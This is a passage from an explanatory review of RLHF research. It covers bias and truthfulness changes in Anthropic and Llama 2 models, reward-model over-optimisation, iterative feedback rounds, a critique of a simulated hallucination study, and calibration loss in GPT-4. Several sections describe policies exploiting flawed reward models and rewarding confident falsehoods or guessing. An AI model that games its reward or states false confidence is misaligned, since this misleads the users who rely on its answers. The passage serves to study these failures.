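The overall score is the average absolute value of these numbers, so a higher score means more bias. The RLHF models scored higher than the models they started from, and the scores for individual occupations before and after training were very strongly correlated.

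Bai and colleagues attribute the increase to RLHF concentrating probability on fewer answers, much like sampling from the original model at a lower temperature (a setting that makes likely words even more likely). The RLHF models behaved much like the starting model at a temperature of about 0.6. At that temperature, an occupation that was twice as probable after "gentleman" as after "lady" becomes roughly 2^(1/0.6), or 3.2, times as probable. The model expresses the same stereotype more consistently. Anthropic's models became more positive about everyone, but the one gap that Anthropic could measure well remained and perhaps grew.

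### Llama 2 from version 1 to version 5

Meta worked on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 27,540 examples for supervised fine-tuning, followed by about 1.4 million human comparisons. The first weekly batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, almost as many as the first seven batches combined. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between replies from two different model variants, and marked how much better the chosen one was. As the models improved, the share of pairs that annotators could barely tell apart rose sharply.

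Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. It used the safety score as the reward when a prompt might draw an unsafe reply or when a reply's safety score was very low, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Neither reward model targeted truthfulness, but Meta took one precaution against hallucination by building both from checkpoints of the chat model, so that they would contain the same information. A reward model that lacks information the chat model has can favour hallucinated answers because it can't detect that they are wrong.

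As comparisons came in, Meta trained better reward models and produced five successive chat models, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. If the versions were evenly spaced over the 14 weeks, there was a new one about every three weeks. Up to V4, Meta used only rejection sampling. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated several answers to each prompt, the latest reward model picked the best, and Meta fine-tuned both the large model and the smaller ones on the chosen answers. After V4, Meta added PPO on top of the rejection-sampling model.

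Reinforcement learning with PPO took 200 to 400 iterations of about 330 seconds each on the largest model, or roughly 18 to 37 hours. Most of the three months was spent collecting judgments. How quickly RLHF changes a production model therefore depends mostly on how quickly a company can gather comparisons worth training on.

### The skill that version 3 lost

V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing lines that rhyme. Until then, Meta had taken each version's training answers only from the version before it, so V3 learned only from V2's samples. Touvron and colleagues suspect forgetting but do not establish the cause. The likely reason is that Meta started each version again from the base model, so V3 could pick up a skill only if it still appeared in V2's winning answers. From V4 on, Meta also used the best samples from all earlier versions. Touvron and colleagues say this fixed the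 problem but give no figures.

The loss matters for hallucination because it did not show up in the preference scores. Meta's overall results were still improving when people reading the output noticed the bad rhymes. A model could lose a habit such as admitting ignorance in the same way if the reward model seldom picked answers that showed it, and rising preference scores would not reveal that either. Meta did not report testing for this in any of the five versions.

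### Llama 2 before and after fine-tuning

Meta tested the pretrained models and the finished chat models for truthfulness, toxicity and bias. In the table below, the TruthfulQA figure is the share of answers that an automatic judge rated both true and informative. The ToxiGen figure is the share of toxic completions to prompts about minority groups. In BOLD, models continue the opening words of Wikipedia sentences about people from various groups, and the tone of the text is scored from −1 to 1. The BOLD columns give the difference between the highest and lowest group averages, calculated from Meta's results.

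| Parameters | TruthfulQA | Toxic output | BOLD gap, race | BOLD gap, gender | BOLD gap, religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 33% → 57% | 21% → 0% | 0.16 → 0.15 | 0.13 → 0.08 | 0.18 → 0.17 |
| 13 billion | 42% → 62% | 26% → 0% | 0.17 → 0.13 | 0.12 → 0.07 | 0.16 → 0.31 |
| 34 billion | 43% → 67% | 21% → 0.02% | 0.14 → 0.11 | 0.20 → 0.03 | 0.10 → 0.19 |
| 70 billion | 50% → 64% | 25% → 0.01% | 0.24 → 0.11 | 0.16 → 0.05 | 0.22 → 0.08 |

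The TruthfulQA gains are large, and abstention does not explain them, since the judge rated at least 93% of answers informative both before and after fine-tuning. But the comparison covers everything Meta did after pretraining, including training on demonstrations by people told to be truthful and on safe answers the model had produced under a special prompt. Demonstrations did little for InstructGPT's TruthfulQA score, so RLHF plausibly produced much of Llama 2's gain, but Meta does not report the SFT model's score, which would settle the question. The gains may also be overstated, because the judge was a fine-tuned GPT-3 model and automatic grading had overstated InstructGPT's improvement on the same test.

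Fine-tuning nearly eliminated toxic output on that test, along with the gaps between groups. Before fine-tuning, the share of the largest model's outputs that were toxic ranged from 17% for prompts about people with physical disabilities to 33% for prompts about Mexicans. Afterwards, it was 0.16% for prompts about women and zero for every other group.

The results on BOLD are more mixed. In Llama 2's chat models, tone became more positive for nearly every group. The gaps for race and gender narrowed at all four sizes, although the change for race in the smallest model is too small to mean much. The religion gap almost doubled in the two middle-sized models, mainly because their text about Islam and Sikhism became much more positive than their text about some other religions. Even the narrowing is hard to interpret, because scores cannot go above 1 and a model that adds a few warm words to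 everything can narrow the gaps by pushing all groups towards the top of the scale.

### What the companies measured by round

| Measurement | Bai and colleagues | Touvron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Preference, judged by people | Snapshots within the final run, and static against mixed data | Final models only |
| Preference, judged by a model | Reward score during training | Each version against ChatGPT, judged by Meta's reward models and by GPT-4 |
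| Resistance to harmful prompts | Not given by round | Improvement over several rounds of attack |
| Variety of answers to factual questions | Not given | Several versions |
| TruthfulQA | Static-data models only | Pretrained and final models only |
| Tone or bias towards groups | Not given by round | Pretrained and final models only |

Meta's Llama 2 chat model overtook ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3, according to Meta's own reward models. When GPT-4 judged the responses instead, the latest version's win rate was lower but still above 60%. When people compared the largest model with ChatGPT on a different set of prompts, Llama 2 won 36% of the time, tied 31.5% and lost the rest.

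The attack results come closest to showing how the model's real behaviour changed over time. Testers trying to get harmful output from the 7-billion-parameter model at first found 1.8 successful prompts per person per hour. After several rounds of testing and retraining over several months, they found 0.45. This fourfold improvement in resisting attack is substantial, but it doesn't measure factual accuracy or equal treatment.

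Another of Meta's curves shows that successive versions of Llama 2 gave increasingly similar answers when asked the same factual question 25 times, while their poems and other creative answers stayed varied. This shows greater consistency but not greater accuracy, because a model that used to name the wrong capital half the time could become consistent by always naming the right one or by always naming the wrong one.

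Human preference cannot replace the missing truthfulness curve either. Judges preferred the largest Llama 2 chat model to ChatGPT on factual questions, but ChatGPT scored higher on TruthfulQA, 78% to 64%. Touvron and colleagues found cases in which both models were right and the judge liked Llama 2's style better. They warn that these results "do not indicate the hallucination rate of either model".

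Published factuality scores by round are still hard to find for production models. Reflection tracked confident errors while training Beam on factual questions, but only within a run, and an automatic judge supplied the reward. Anthropic later measured bias by training step, not by round. *CharacterFlywheel* reports accuracy for successive batches of human judgments, and its reward models showed no catastrophic forgetting as new batches arrived. However, this shows that the models could still predict which reply people would choose, not that the replies became more factual.

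## Four simulated rounds of feedback and the limits of a learned reward

Measuring a policy's true quality at every step of every round would take a great many human judgments, so most researchers who study the question replace people with a large reward model, which can score any answer. If one accepts that model's scores as the truth, the resulting curves show how fast optimisation improves a policy, when it starts to make it worse, and how much of the damage new rounds can repair.

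### A curve for over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project to label 100,000 pairs of answers, with the higher-scoring answer always marked as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each small reward model and scored the results with the large one. In this setup the large model's score is the true reward, but the policy is trained only on the small model's score.

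They optimised with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, and with best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, as in Anthropic's rejection sampling, and leaves the policy unchanged. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 nats for the best of 16 answers.

With both methods, true reward first rose and later fell, while the small reward model's score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues fitted the true reward with two formulas in d, the square root of the KL divergence:

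R(d) = d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d(a − b d) for best-of-n

The starting model has a true reward of zero. The coefficient a governs the early gains and b governs how quickly they erode, and each method has its own values. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different shapes rather than deriving them. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

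Take an invented case with a = 1 and b = 0.3, so that R(d) = d(1 − 0.3 ln d):

| d | KL divergence (nats) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 784 | 0.0 |

The slope of the curve is a − b − b ln d, which is zero at d = exp(a/b − 1), or about 10.3 here. True reward returns to its starting value at d = exp(a/b), or about 28. The second distance is e (about 2.72) times the first, whatever a and b are.

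Further algebra shows that a policy at a fraction f of the distance to the peak has made f(1 − ln f) of the peak gain, which is 60% at a quarter of the distance and 85% at half. In these experiments the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of PPO steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Most of the gain from a fixed reward model therefore comes early in the run, and a run twice as long as the best one loses about 39% of the peak gain. A developer without a judge would see only the reward model's score and couldn't tell from it that the gain had started to fall.

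Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike those the reward model trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. Random error in the reward model isn't enough to explain the fall. If the score were the true reward plus independent noise of equal variance, and both were normally distributed, half of every gain in score would be a gain in true reward. True reward would then rise more slowly than the score but never drop.

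A KL penalty did not fix this in their runs. It made the policy stop sooner, but the true reward at any given distance was no higher than without it. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Dropping the separate reward model does not avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

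### Larger reward models, more comparisons and ensembles

In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, a larger reward model barely changed a but reduced b. In the example, cutting b from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from d = 10.3 to about 20 and raises its height from 3.1 to 5.0. A larger policy made less difference. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better and so gained less from training than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at nearly the same distance.

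More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved true reward substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times had no effect on it.

Gao and colleagues had no simple formula for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter judge, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest attainable true reward grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

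The reasoning behind the formula is fairly simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data say nothing about which of the remaining answers are good. The best that anyone can do is to find the best of those 2M. If quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of n random draws lies about σ√(2 ln n) above the average. Aouad and colleagues combine this with the limit that comes from moving only K nats from the starting model, and prove that

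gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only about 37%. The formula also suggests how far to optimise: K should grow with the logarithm of the data, because moving further invites over-optimisation and stopping earlier wastes information.

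The experimental fit is close, but for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fits about as well as the square root of the logarithm. The theory also assumes that all the comparisons were chosen in advance, without knowing which answers are good. Feedback rounds use new comparisons drawn from the latest policy's answers, so the theorem does not limit what those rounds can achieve.

A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, such as the 67–74% that Anthropic reported, is a poor guide to the quality of the policy it will produce. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models that write out a verdict, some of them after reasoning about it. On a writing task, the reasoning versions did better on a fixed test set but usually produced worse policies. Larger reward models produced better policies, and the gains continued even when the reward model was bigger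 than the policy.

Developers who can't afford a larger reward model can train several small ones. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five on the same comparisons with different random seeds, then combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose the five give an invented citation scores of 2.0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.0, and all give an honest answer 0.3. The citation's average is higher than the honest answer's, at 0.5, but its lowest score is 0.0 and its average minus half the variance is about 0.22, both below 0.3.

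Coste and colleagues randomly flipped a quarter of the labels to mimic disagreement between human labellers. With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles improved final true reward by up to 70–75% over single reward models, and the two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the policy noticeably worse.

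Ensembles catch mistakes that the reward models don't share. They help much less with mistakes in the labels, because all five models learn from the same labels. Random mislabelling tends to average out over thousands of comparisons, but labellers' consistent preference for confident answers does not. If all five models score a confident falsehood at 0.8 and the truth at 0.3, all three rules pick the falsehood.

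### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Gao and colleagues studied a single round but worked out what their formula implies for several. Suppose a developer splits one run of length d into k shorter runs, retrains the reward model before each, and starts each run where the last one ended. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the final true reward is b·d·ln k higher than after a single run. In the example with d = 10.3, one run gives 3.1, two give 5.2, three give 6.5 and four give 7.4, so each extra round adds less than the one before. The gain comes entirely from avoiding the unfamiliar answers that make a reward model unreliable. Retraining does not reduce random error, which Gao and colleagues associate with a.

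Wolf and colleagues tested repeated rounds of feedback directly, using a small policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 or 160 million. The judge was a 7-billion-parameter reward model built to predict human preferences. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, the judge picked the better answer of each pair, and a newly trained reward model guided the PPO training. They ran every arrangement with eight random seeds, except one with four, and scored the policies on 2,000 held-out instructions.

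They varied three choices that a company also has to make. The reward model could train on only the latest comparisons, on all comparisons to date, or on a fixed-size sample drawn from all rounds. The policy could learn from only the newest reward model or from a combination of old and new ones. Each round could start from the SFT model, the previous round's policy, or a blend of the two.

In the first round, true reward collapsed to below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. When Wolf and colleagues restarted from the SFT model each time, the fourth round's policies kept a positive true reward even at high divergences. The gap between the reward model's average score and the judge's shrank with each round, but the improvements got smaller and began to level off after three rounds. Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds in every arrangement, and comparing average scores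 missed part of it. At high divergences, the reward model's and the judge's scores still had differently shaped distributions, even where their averages had moved closer together.

Pooling all the comparisons worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats, and its advantage was visible by the second round. By the fourth round the pool had four times as many comparisons as a single round, so some of the benefit comes from the amount of data rather than its freshness. But the arrangements that used only one round's worth of data also avoided the collapse, so fresh comparisons help even without more data.

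The improvement over the first round may not be as large in production models. Wolf and colleagues' first reward model was trained on only 1,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than 2,000 did barely better than chance. The threshold may differ between the two studies because they used different models and training settings, but Wolf and colleagues' first round was probably easy to improve on. Anthropic, by contrast, began its weekly cycle with 44,000 helpfulness comparisons.

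When the reward models were small, combining them worked less well than pooling the data. Averaging the scores of successive models did about as well as using the newest one alone. With the larger, 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest did nearly as well as pooling by the fourth round.

Starting each round from the previous policy worked worst. These policies over-optimised again in the second round, and their average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that used the same sampled data but restarted from the SFT model improved every round, so the data cannot be the cause. Wolf and colleagues point to a loss of variety. After long optimisation the policy gives much the same answer every time, so a better reward model has few alternatives to reinforce. Blending the old policy with its own starting point helped on average, but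 it did not recover the runs that had over-optimised most.

This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues' calculation, in which every round continues from the last, probably because the two differ in how far each round goes. Their calculation splits one run into short stretches that each stop well before the peak, whereas Wolf and colleagues' first round could run far past it. Continuing from an earlier policy may be safe if the developer stops in time, but that requires knowing where the peak is. Anthropic avoided the problem by training each week's policy afresh.

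Each seed of each arrangement took about 35 hours on a single processor for all four rounds, or roughly nine hours a round. That pace depends on free labels and tiny models, so it can't be used to estimate how many weeks a company would need.

Later experiments broadly support this picture, though they are not exact replications. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model in stages on the original comparisons, giving more weight to those that resemble what the policy now writes. This method reached a higher final reward with no new labels, while ordinary PPO stalled early. So at least part of the benefit of a new round comes from making the reward model accurate for the current policy's answers, which does not always require new judgments. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) ran five rounds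 on a model deliberately built so that its better answers carried a bias. Early rounds amplified the bias, while the fifth largely suppressed it but somewhat reduced quality. Both the four-round and the five-round experiments used labels from a model rather than from people.

### When the judge prefers the false answer

In all of these simulations, the judge is right by definition. If the simulated judge rewards confident falsehoods, a policy that produces more of them gets a higher "true" reward. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. Wolf and colleagues did not measure hallucination or bias in any round. They found that repeated feedback brings a reward model closer to its judge. Whether that makes the policy more truthful depends on the judge.

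In the earlier example, the starting model gave a false answer 30% of the time. One round of training with a reward gap of 0.5 in that answer's favour multiplied its odds by about 2.72, raising its share to 54%.

Now suppose the judge really prefers the false answer, so every new reward model has the same gap of 0.5. If each round restarts from the original model, the false share ends at 54% again. If each round continues from the last policy and also measures the KL penalty from that policy, the odds of a false answer grow by a factor of 2.72 each round. The false share goes from 30% to 54%, then 76%, then 90%.

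The outcome is very different if the judge prefers the truth and only the first reward model got it wrong. Fresh comparisons then reverse the gap from the second round on:

| Who makes the mistake | Each round starts from | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, every round | Original model | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Judge, every round | Last policy | 54% | 76% | 90% |
| Reward model, first round only | Original model | 54% | 14% | 14% |
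| Reward model, first round only | Last policy | 54% | 30% | 14% |

New rounds of feedback quickly correct the reward model's mistake but never the judge's. If each round continues training the previous round's policy, the second round only returns the policy to where it began. Restarting the policy each round keeps the judge's mistake from compounding, but it also keeps gains from accumulating when the judge is right. With a judge who preferred the truth from the start, the false share would fall to 14%, 5% and 2% over three rounds of continued training, but only to 14% with restarts.

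The model from which the KL penalty is measured matters as much as the starting point. If the developer continues from the last policy but still measures the penalty from the original model, the ideal end point stays at 54% however many rounds there are. The example also assumes that every round reaches its ideal end point and that the gap never changes. In practice the gap may narrow if labellers see a false answer often enough to notice the error, or if they are told to check facts. A fixed gap is still plausible when labellers can't easily spot the falsehood, as with the dead web addresses that Anthropic's workers often preferred.

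Repeated rounds can also go wrong with a perfectly good judge, because the policy's answers become the reward model's next training data. An ordinary policy update treats the reward model as fixed and favours whatever answers score well now. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that training the next reward model on those answers can reinforce the errors the policy is exploiting. In small experiments where they knew the true quality of every output, the policy first moved towards the best one and then drifted away. This was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. When the reward model had more capacity, ordinary repeated training often did much better, which fits the advantage of larger reward models in the other studies.

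Their remedy adjusts the reward for answers that the current reward model overrates. One version finds these answers by asking the judge. Another uses fewer resources. It compares the last two reward models and lowers the reward for an answer if its score relative to a reference answer has just fallen, on the assumption that retraining has begun to correct an overestimate.

Gauthier and colleagues tried both versions on a language model with about a billion parameters over 500 short rounds, then used TruthfulQA to compare the results with ordinary repeated training. A second language model judged which answer was better. The version that used the judge won 440 comparisons, lost 256 and tied 121. The other version had a much smaller lead, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. These results don't measure the share of true answers or include a comparison with the model before training, so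 ordinary repeated training could have made the model more or less truthful.

### The ten-cycle study

One published study seems to supply the missing data on hallucination by round. *Automating RLHF-Based Hallucination Tracking* (Al-Yaychli, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) reports that hallucination fell from 50% to below 1% over ten cycles of RLHF in GPT-3.5-Turbo and three small models (Phi-1, Sheared-LLaMA and a version of DeepSeek-Coder). The paper concludes that these results emphatically validate the method. If they did, they would be the most direct evidence available on how quickly RLHF works.

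However, the procedure Al-Yaychli and colleagues describe does not train the models. They began with 1,000 texts, half of them labeled "hallucination". In each cycle, a model added up to five tokens (words or parts of words) to every text. A program then simulated human feedback by giving each remaining "hallucination" label a 40% chance of changing to "correct". Labels that were already "correct" never changed. The hallucination rate they report is the share of texts still labeled "hallucination". They describe policy updates in their general account of RLHF, but their account of the experiment includes no step that changes a model's weights.

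The result therefore follows from arithmetic. If 60% of the labels remain after each cycle, the rate after t cycles is about 50% × 0.6^t, which is 30% after one cycle and 0.3% after ten. Al-Yaychli and colleagues give early rates of 30.2%, 29.6% and 28.4% for three of the models, and final rates between 0.1% and 0.4% for all four. Those final rates amount to one to four remaining labels in a set of 1,000 texts, and the formula predicts three. The differences between models are about as large as chance would produce.

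The study also reports an "intrinsic" hallucination rate, which rose to 100% for DeepSeek-Coder and fell to about zero for Phi-1. Al-Yaychli and colleagues present this as a hidden risk behind the visible improvement. They calculate the rate with a preset formula that starts at 50% and grows by a quarter in each cycle, up to 100%, with an optional correction that slows the growth. The formula does not take into account what a model wrote, and they do not explain why the rate changed so differently across four models with the same settings. Their third measure is the average of the other two.

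Both the fall and the hidden rise are simulated, and the reported rate falls because more errors escape notice, not because the model makes fewer. Al-Yaychli and colleagues intended the 40% chance to represent biased labellers who pass real hallucinations as correct. Less careful labellers would have made the rate fall faster, and with labellers who never missed a hallucination, it would have stayed at 50% for all ten cycles.

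## GPT-4's loss of calibration and the incentive to guess

OpenAI did not publish hallucination rates for successive rounds of GPT-4's training, but it tested the model before and after RLHF. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 was much better at rejecting popular misconceptions after RLHF, but its probabilities were a worse guide to whether it was right. This loss of calibration matters for hallucination because a model can only abstain on the questions it is likely to get wrong if its confidence tracks its accuracy.

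### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI measured calibration on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It recorded the probability that GPT-4 gave to each of the options A, B, C and D, grouped the options by probability, and checked what share of each group was correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap between a group's probability and its share of correct options, with each group b weighted by its share of the N options:

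error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

GPT-4's calibration error, the average gap between its probabilities and its accuracy, grew from 0.7 percentage points in the base model to 7.4 after RLHF. In OpenAI's plots, the base model's results lie close to the line where accuracy equals probability, while the RLHF model's results lie well away from it.

These figures cover all four options, including those the model would not choose. If the four probabilities add up to one, they average 25%, and exactly a quarter of the options are correct, so overconfidence in some options must balance underconfidence in others. GPT-4's 0.074 is therefore not comparable with calibration errors that cover only the chosen answer. The plots also don't measure the confidence GPT-4 expresses in words or how often it declines to answer.

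OpenAI found that the base and RLHF versions of GPT-4 did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams it tried. On TruthfulQA, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but it improved greatly after RLHF. OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions, so some of that gain may come from training on them.

The comparison holds the base model fixed, but it covers everything OpenAI did after pre-training, including extra rewards for safe behaviour from automatic classifiers. OpenAI gave no results for an SFT model or for any point during the training, so nobody outside the company can tell which step damaged calibration or how quickly.

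### How a model can improve on one test and get worse on the other

A multiple-choice score depends on which answer the model gives the highest probability, while calibration depends on how high that probability is. Suppose that on many questions a base model gives one answer 70% and another 30%, and the first is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated on these questions. Suppose also that the reward model has no better information and scores each answer by its chance of being right, 0.7 or 0.3. With β at 0.25, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the first answer by exp(0.4/0.25), or about 5, which raises its probability to 92%.

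This model scores the same as before on an exam that takes its most probable answer. A user who receives one randomly sampled answer now gets the right one 67% of the time instead of 58%. But when the model's leading answer has a probability of 92%, that answer is right only 70% of the time, a calibration error of 22 points. Rewarding correct answers was enough to cause this, even if no rater preferred bluffing.

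TruthfulQA's questions also target popular errors, unlike MMLU's, so a base model can be well calibrated over MMLU's thousands of exam questions and still be badly wrong on TruthfulQA's few hundred. RLHF can change the top answer on those few hundred and sharpen the probabilities everywhere else. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-4 rejected the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. In another, it still chose "Presley" instead of the correct answer, "Perkins", as the surname of a rock singer called Elvis whose father was an actor.

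The base model also affects how useful a model's probabilities are. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that on US medical licensing questions, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time on answers it gave an average probability of 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar probability. This comparison is between model generations and doesn't measure the effect of RLHF on either model.

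### Whether preference training causes the overconfidence

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, looked for the same loss of calibration in other models, including the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, at sizes from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. If seven of ten answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%.

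On four sets of questions, base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but instruction-tuned models were not. The base and SFT versions of Mistral-7B were better calibrated than a version trained with DPO, which suggests that the preference stage reduced calibration.

Nakkiran and colleagues trace the calibration of base models to the pre-training objective. If a base model gave the answers it rated most likely a probability of 70% but they were right only 60% of the time, lowering those probabilities would improve its predictions of text, and pre-training tends to make such easy improvements. Training on a reward does not make this correction. The theory also requires a model to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. Step-by-step reasoning makes that hard, and base models that reasoned before answering lost their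 calibration too. Some of the overconfidence of current models may therefore come from reasoning rather than preference training.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, give a similar explanation for particular training methods. SFT adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often each answer occurs in the training data. PPO and GRPO keep adding probability to answers that score even slightly above average, until the model is nearly certain of them. DPO widens the gap between chosen and rejected answers without regard to how often either is right.

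They then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, for 1,600 steps with each of three methods on the same data and tested it on seven tasks. The ranking score in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Calibration error | Ranking score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
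| Before further training | 0.163 | 0.806 | 78.2% |
| After SFT | 0.034 | 0.879 | 82.0% |
| After GRPO | 0.135 | 0.809 | 80.6% |
| After DPO | 0.117 | 0.785 | 81.3% |

SFT removed about four fifths of the calibration error. GRPO and DPO both lowered the calibration error, and only DPO lowered the ranking score, although according to the abstract both methods "degraded confidence reliability". Xie and colleagues attribute the lower error to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy without making the model less confident.

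The starting model had already been through GRPO, so the experiment can show that SFT restores calibration but not that reinforcement learning caused the loss. Xie and colleagues analyze PPO only in theory. They also trained the model on the same seven tasks they tested, including examples in which it had to judge whether its own answer was correct, so SFT directly trained the skill they were measuring. SFT may improve calibration less on unfamiliar questions.

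Still, the repair made a practical difference. Xie and colleagues had the model look up documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions the original model looked up only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all its confidence scores were close to zero or one. After SFT, the same change raised the share from about 2% to 84%.

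Confidence stated in words has a more direct link to human feedback. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) attached made-up confidence scores to answers and had reward models rate them. When two copies of the same good answer differed only in stated confidence, ArmoRM, a widely available reward model, scored the copy marked 7 to 10 above the one marked 0 to 3 in 97% of cases. For bad answers, the figure was 87%. When the bad answer carried the high confidence score and the good answer the low one, the number of pairs in which ArmoRM scored the bad answer higher rose from 231 to 1,754, out of nearly 3,000.

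By the covariance rule, training against such a reward model should make policies state high confidence more often, and the RLHF models that Leng and colleagues tested did give scores mostly near the top of the scale. But their results also contain the best evidence that RLHF can leave calibration intact. They compared SFT and ordinary PPO versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on six question sets, each with two prompt styles. Leng and colleagues say PPO makes calibration worse, yet its calibration error was lower than SFT's in 13 of the 24 comparisons (nine of twelve for Llama and four of twelve for Mistral).

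The largest improvement was on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where Llama reasoned before answering. Its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26 while its accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 98% before PPO and nearly 100% after. RLHF therefore reduced the calibration error by making more answers correct, and a user still could not tell correct answers from wrong ones by asking how sure the model was.

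### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

Even a perfectly calibrated base model makes errors. Kalai and Vempala showed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a model that predicts text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know", and argued that the way developers grade models makes hallucination persist after pre-training.

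Their first step is to show that writing only true statements is harder than telling true statements from false ones. Let V be the set of plausible true statements and E the set of plausible false ones. Let A be the set of statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. One can use A as a test of truth by calling everything in it true and everything else false. Try the test on a mixture of half real training statements and half random falsehoods, and let e be its error rate. If the training text is free of errors, then

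share of false statements the model writes ≥ 2e − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to A and the share of the training distribution that lies in A.

The proof splits 2e into the share of training statements outside A and the share of falsehoods inside it. The model gives each falsehood inside A a probability above 1/|E|, so their share of E is at most the total probability the model gives them. The share of training statements outside A is at most δ more than the probability the model gives to everything outside A. That probability is the probability of the remaining falsehoods plus at most |V|/|E| for true statements. Adding the two bounds gives the inequality.

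A person's birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and no pattern in the text helps a model predict a birthday that the text doesn't mention. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, we should expect at least 20% of the model's birthdays to be wrong. The bound uses the facts seen once to estimate those not seen at all, a method that goes back to Alan Turing.

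The δ in the inequality measures how far a model is from being calibrated to the training text, and pre-training keeps it small. A model with a large δ can avoid errors, for example by saying "I don't know" far more often than the text does. Such a model could still be right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, so the theorem allows a model to have both few errors and reliable confidence.

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but most tests score "I don't know" as 0, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, can still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains a hallucination.

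They propose to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to state the threshold t in the question. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

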